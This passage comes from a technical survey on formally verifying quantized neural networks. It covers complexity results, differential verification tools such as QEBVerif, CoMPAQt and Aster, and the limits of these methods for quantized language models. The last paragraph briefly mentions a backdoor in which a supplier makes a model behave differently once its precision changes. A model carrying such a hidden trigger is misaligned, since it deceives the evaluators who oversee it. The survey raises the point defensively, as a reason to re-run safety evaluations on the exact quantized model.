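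Verification is difficult because the property has to hold for every possible graph, and a counterexample can be very large. With 30 layers, the result at one node can depend on nodes up to 30 steps away. Even if each node reads from only two neighbours, that can be about two billion nodes. A graph of that size is too large to be a witness, but a program can explore it one branch at a time and discard each branch when it is finished, so polynomial memory is enough.

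If the number of layers is fixed and the number of neighbours is small, the graph is small enough to serve as a witness, so finding a counterexample is again in NP.

Some graph networks also add up the values of all nodes at every layer, which is called a global readout. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that finding a counterexample is then NEXPTIME-complete. A readout connects every node to every other, so the program can't discard a branch after checking it. Since NEXPTIME is larger than NP, this problem is harder than verifying an ordinary ReLU network over the reals, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

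This matters less in practice because many applications limit the size of their graphs. Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that finding a counterexample with a bounded number of nodes is NP-complete, and they provide a prototype that finds one. A developer who can state such a limit should include it in the specification.

### Why the same class can mean different running times

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-number solvers. This conclusion is too optimistic if it means the tools will be equally fast. Two NP-complete problems translate into each other in polynomial time, but the translation can be much larger than the original and can hide the structure that made the original manageable.

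A recent result on 3-SAT shows that an asymptotic bound can reveal little about practice. Researchers had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Given the network construction above, the hypothesis implied that verification time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, with a proof formalized in the Lean proof assistant.

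This removes a theoretical reason to expect exponential running times, but it doesn't provide a faster verifier. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm OpenAI announced avoids trying every assignment only on formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Every current complete verifier takes exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts branch and bound with relaxations, such as the linear bounds described earlier, which run in polynomial time but are incomplete. The best real-number verifiers combine the two, and the tighter the relaxation, the fewer ReLUs they must split.

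Rounding makes those splits less effective. The example neuron from the previous section computes η = (9·x1 − 20·x2)/16, which lies between −4.125 and 7.875. In the real-number model, the usual relaxation allows outputs up to about 2.7 at η = 0, where the correct output is 0. Splitting the neuron at zero removes this error because the ReLU is a straight line on each side.

In the quantized network, the output is η rounded down, with negative values set to 0. After a split at zero, the positive side is still a staircase with eight steps, from 0 to 7. Linear constraints can only enclose the staircase in a band almost one unit wide. The verifier needs seven more splits to separate all eight steps and remove the error entirely.

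Sälzer and Lange's proof of membership in NP works for any piecewise-linear activation function, including one that rounds and clamps, but the witness must list which piece each neuron is on. An 8-bit neuron can have up to 256 pieces, compared with two for a ReLU. Using 8-bit neurons in the digit classifier raises the number of possible lists from 2^32 to as many as 2^256. Verification is in NP for both versions, but a verifier that relies on linear programs has far more cases to rule out for the 8-bit one.

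Henzinger and colleagues note that the clamp's second bend makes linear relaxations less accurate, but that the clamp also limits every neuron's output, so errors in the bounds can't grow indefinitely. They therefore use plain intervals instead of linear bounds.

A verifier doesn't always have to treat each step as a separate case. Each step is a small part of an 8-bit neuron's range, so the relaxation alone can prove the property if the margin is much larger than the combined effect of all the bands. The extra cases matter most for inputs close to the decision boundary and for formats with very few bits, where each step is a larger part of the range.

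## Carrying a guarantee from a full-precision network to its quantized version

Developers often verify a network in full precision, or come to trust it through long testing, and then quantize it for deployment. They could verify the quantized network from scratch with the exact integer methods described earlier, or they could bound how much quantization changed the network's outputs and carry over what they already know about the original.

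### Two possible goals

One goal is to bound the change in the outputs. For some number Δ, the developer proves that

|quantized score of class k − full-precision score of class k| ≤ Δ

for every class k and every input in a region. The other goal is to prove that both networks predict the same class. Neither implies the other. If quantization halved every score, the predicted class would never change but the outputs would differ a lot. And if two scores are almost tied, even a tiny Δ allows the class to change.

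If quantization changes each output score by at most Δ, a robustness certificate can carry over to the quantized network, provided the full-precision margin is large enough. The margin is the difference between two scores, so quantization can lower it by at most 2Δ. If the full-precision margin is at least 0.5 throughout the region and Δ is 0.2, the quantized margin is at least 0.1. The developer therefore needs the verifier's lower bound on the margin as well as the answer "true".

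### Propagating the difference

Bounding each network's outputs separately and subtracting the ranges gives a needlessly large Δ. This method ignores that both networks receive the same input, so even two identical networks would seem to differ.

*Differential verification* instead passes the difference itself from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron has weights w and inputs x in the full-precision network, and weights w̃ and inputs x̃ in the quantized one. Then

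w̃·x̃ − w·x = w̃·(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)·x.

The term w̃·(x̃ − x) passes on the difference from the previous layer, and (w̃ − w)·x adds the effect of rounding the weights. Both are usually much smaller than the neuron's range.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives an example in which a full-precision neuron computes 1.2·x1 − 0.2·x2. The inputs are whole numbers, a from 6 to 12 and b from 3 to 9. The full-precision network scales them to a/15 and b/15, and the quantized network scales them to a/16 and b/16. The quantized neuron has weights 1.25 and −0.25 and rounds its result to a multiple of 0.25.

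| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision neuron | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Quantized neuron | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Difference, by subtracting the ranges** | **−0.67** | **0.64** |
| 1.25 × the difference in x1 | −0.0625 | −0.0313 |
| −0.25 × the difference in x2 | 0.0031 | 0.0094 |
| Weight change 0.05 × x1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Weight change −0.05 × x2 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Rounding the result | −0.125 | 0.125 |
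| **Difference, by adding the five terms** | **−0.194** | **0.133** |

The differential range is a quarter as wide. It is also close to the true range of −0.143 to 0.1, found by trying all 49 inputs with ties rounded up.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with ReluDiff, and refined it in NeuroDiff the same year. Both tools compare two networks that compute in real arithmetic, so they can bound the effect of rounding the weights. But Zhang, Song and Sun point out that the tools can't handle a network that also rounds its intermediate values. This matters even in the small network that contains the example neuron. In a slightly smaller region, the largest output error is 0.044 if only the weights are quantized and 0.067 if everything is, so a bound of 0.05 based on the weights alone would be false for the fully quantized network.

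### QEBVerif

QEBVerif handles networks whose weights and intermediate values are both quantized. It works in two stages, the first of which is differential propagation. One version of this stage uses plain intervals, as in the table above, and a slower symbolic version keeps linear expressions of the inputs, as DeepPoly does. At each neuron, one network applies a ReLU and the other a clamp, so the tool has to handle 18 combinations of cases, compared with 9 for two ReLUs.

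If the resulting bound is too loose, the second stage encodes both networks as one MILP, adds the difference ranges from the first stage as constraints, and searches for an input where the error reaches the limit. This search makes the method complete, given enough time and an exact solver.

The next table compares the first stage with subtracting ranges for 8-bit MNIST networks. Each network has 150 tasks, one for each combination of 30 images and five error limits (1, 2, 4, 6 and 8). Each pixel may change by up to 3 levels. The widths are averages for the predicted class's score.

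| Hidden layers | Parameters | Width, subtracting ranges | Width, symbolic differences | Proved, subtracting ranges | Proved, symbolic differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 79,500 | 7.95 | 1.02 | 64 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 89,600 | 24.58 | 2.14 | 0 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 99,700 | 55.42 | 3.48 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 669,700 | 32.43 | 2.39 | 1 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 0 | 27 |

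Tracking differences helps most in deep networks, where the separate ranges grow quickly. With very few bits, though, it can do worse than subtracting those ranges. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance network, at the smallest radius, subtracting ranges proved 15 of 25 tasks and the symbolic method proved none. The rounding errors were large and accumulated through the layers, while the clamp kept the quantized network's range small.

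The first stage alone proved the error limit in 60.19% of 2,700 tasks, which covered every network except the largest. Both stages together settled 88.59% within an hour per task, either proving the limit or showing that it didn't hold. Without the difference ranges as extra constraints, they settled 85.67%.

For classifiers, the tool bounds only the score of the predicted class, so a competitor's score could still rise by more than Δ. Carrying over a certificate therefore requires a bound for every class. The tool also computes in float32 and calls Gurobi, so its own arithmetic needs the protections described earlier.

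### Returning the full-precision network's class

In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) pursue the second goal for every possible input instead of a small region. A quantized network usually disagrees with the original on some inputs, so they detect the inputs on which it might disagree and send those to a more precise network.

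For each class c, the tool CoMPAQt considers all inputs that the quantized network assigns to c and the full-precision network doesn't. It computes the quantized network's largest margin on these inputs and uses it as a threshold. If the quantized network predicts c with a margin above the threshold, the full-precision network must predict c too.

Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network predicts that class with a margin of 2. That is below the 8-bit threshold, and the 12-bit margin would probably be below its threshold too, so the program runs the 16-bit network next. If the new margin exceeds the 16-bit threshold for the class the 16-bit network predicts, the program returns that class. Otherwise it runs the full-precision network.

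Finding a threshold means solving a MILP over both networks and all inputs. An exact encoding of an 8-bit neuron would need ten binary variables. CoMPAQt uses at most two, for the ends of the clamp, and replaces the steps between them with a band half a step wide on either side. It also uses differential propagation to limit how much corresponding neurons can differ. On one network for predicting credit defaults, leaving out both techniques made the thresholds about 12 times higher on average. Each optimization was limited to 90 minutes on 32 cores. If the solver stops early, it still returns an upper bound, so the threshold is higher than necessary but still valid.

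The networks are small, and the table covers those with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds the threshold.

| Task | Actual agreement at 8 bits | Guaranteed at 8 bits | Guaranteed at 12 bits | Guaranteed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult Census) | 98.69% | 64.05% | 96.27% | 99.67% |
| Credit default | 99.82% | 80.75% | 99.04% | 99.9% |
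| MNIST | 98.66% | 13.95% | 90.98% | 99.42% |

On MNIST, the 8-bit network almost always agrees with the original, but the threshold confirms this for only one image in seven. The program therefore has to run a second network for most images, and starting at 12 bits takes less computation than starting at 8. Averaged over all the networks quantized after training, starting at 8 bits took 4.27 times less computation than running float32 and 2.1 times more than running the 8-bit network alone. These figures are estimates of the computation needed for multiplications, based on the number of bits, and not measured running times. The device also has to store every version of the network, including the original.

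Rare disagreements can matter, as a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions shows. The networks chose a manoeuvre every second for 300 seconds, so one different choice changed all the later inputs. Over 10,000 flights, paths differed from the full-precision ones by an average of 22 km with 8-bit networks and 1.4 km with 16-bit networks. CoMPAQt reproduced every path exactly, using less than a sixth of the resources that float32 needs for multiplication.

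The word "floating-point" in the paper's title is misleading, because the MILP treats the original network as a real-number function. If that function's two highest scores are almost tied, the float32 program may choose a different class than the function does. To cover such cases, the tool could compute each threshold over all inputs where the real-number margin is at most the rounding allowance from earlier, instead of at most zero. The quantized network would also need an allowance if it adds its products in floating point.

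The published constraints can also exclude values that a neuron can output, because they cap its rounded value at the largest value it can have before rounding. If that maximum is 0.16 and the rounding step is 0.1, the neuron can output 0.2, but the constraints don't allow more than 0.16. A threshold could therefore be slightly too low.

For devices with no room for precise networks, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose a group of low-precision networks trained separately for the same task. The program returns the first answer that exceeds its network's threshold, and warns the user if none does. With four 8-bit networks that predict credit default, 99.97% of test inputs got an answer above a threshold. But if the second network supplies the answer, the proof shows only that this answer matches the second full-precision network's. If the developer verified only the first full-precision network,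 that network's guarantee doesn't carry over to the answer.

They describe their work as the first formal guarantee that a quantized network's classifications are consistent with the original's. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025), presented a few months earlier, has a closely related aim. It determines the minimum precision that keeps the same class highest-scoring.

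### Choosing the number formats from an error bound

A network that controls a vehicle outputs a steering angle or a speed, so there is no class for quantization to preserve. Its safety proof usually assumes real arithmetic but can tolerate a bounded error in each output. In *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) take that error bound as given and search for the number formats that need the fewest resources while staying within it. Szász and colleagues mention this approach as a promising way to get guarantees for deployed networks.

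The tool Aster first computes the range of every operation, which determines how many bits the operation needs before the binary point. It then solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to choose the number of fraction bits in each layer, minimizing an estimate of the total number of bits. Truncating a result to π fraction bits causes an error of at most 2^−π, and the next layer multiplies incoming errors by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights.

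In a two-layer network with exact inputs and output weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the output layer multiplies errors from the first layer by at most 0.3. Each layer rounds twice, after the weighted sum and after adding the bias. With 5 fraction bits throughout, the output error is at most 0.3 × 2/32 + 2/32, or about 0.081. If the tolerance is 0.1, 5 bits are enough, while 4 bits throughout would allow an error of up to about 0.163. The first layer's weighted sum can use 4 bits if everything else keeps 5, because the output layer shrinks the resulting error.

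Finally, Aster gives each running total enough extra bits that the final sum meets its error limit. For a sum of p products, it adds log2(p) bits, rounded up, plus one more. The result is a complete fixed-point program with a proof that its outputs stay within the tolerance for every input in the specified range.

For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and a tolerance of 0.001, Aster took just under 50 seconds and chose formats of 18 to 34 bits. The resulting program ran in 27 clock cycles on a programmable chip, compared with 178 for code from Daisy, a general-purpose tool. Across 18 controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters, Aster found formats for 15 at a tolerance of 0.001 and for 14 at 0.00001. When Aster fails, a suitable format may still exist, because its error bound is conservative. It succeeded on one of the failed controllers after Lohar and colleagues narrowed the range of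 one input.

They needed to control errors of around 10^−9 for 32-bit numbers. Gurobi's tolerances are far larger than that, so they used the solver SCIP with a tolerance of 10^−15 instead.

An error limit for each output still has to fit into a proof about the whole system, which may run indefinitely. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses safe control under finite precision for such systems.

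### Quantized language models

None of these tools can carry a guarantee over to a large language model served in 8-bit or 4-bit format. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 2,000 times larger than the largest network in the three main studies, which has about 4 million parameters and went through only QEBVerif's first stage.

Language models pose obstacles besides size. The tools handle weighted sums followed by a ReLU or by no activation function. Attention layers also multiply computed values by each other and apply exponentials, so differential verification would need sound rules for those steps. Many 4-bit models store only their weights in 4 bits and convert them back to a 16-bit floating-point format before multiplying. A model of integer arithmetic doesn't describe that program, and the result can again depend on the summation order. Text generation also involves feedback,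 as the simulated flights did, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next.

Murray notes that recent work has applied Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out every kind of proof. But those certificates bound the effect of changing the input, not the effect of quantization, and they assume real arithmetic.

Developers of quantized language models therefore have to rely mainly on testing. A supplier can also make a model behave differently once its precision changes, as Szász and colleagues demonstrated with floating-point classifiers. So developers should repeat every safety evaluation on the exact quantized model they will serve, and again whenever they change the format or quantization method.
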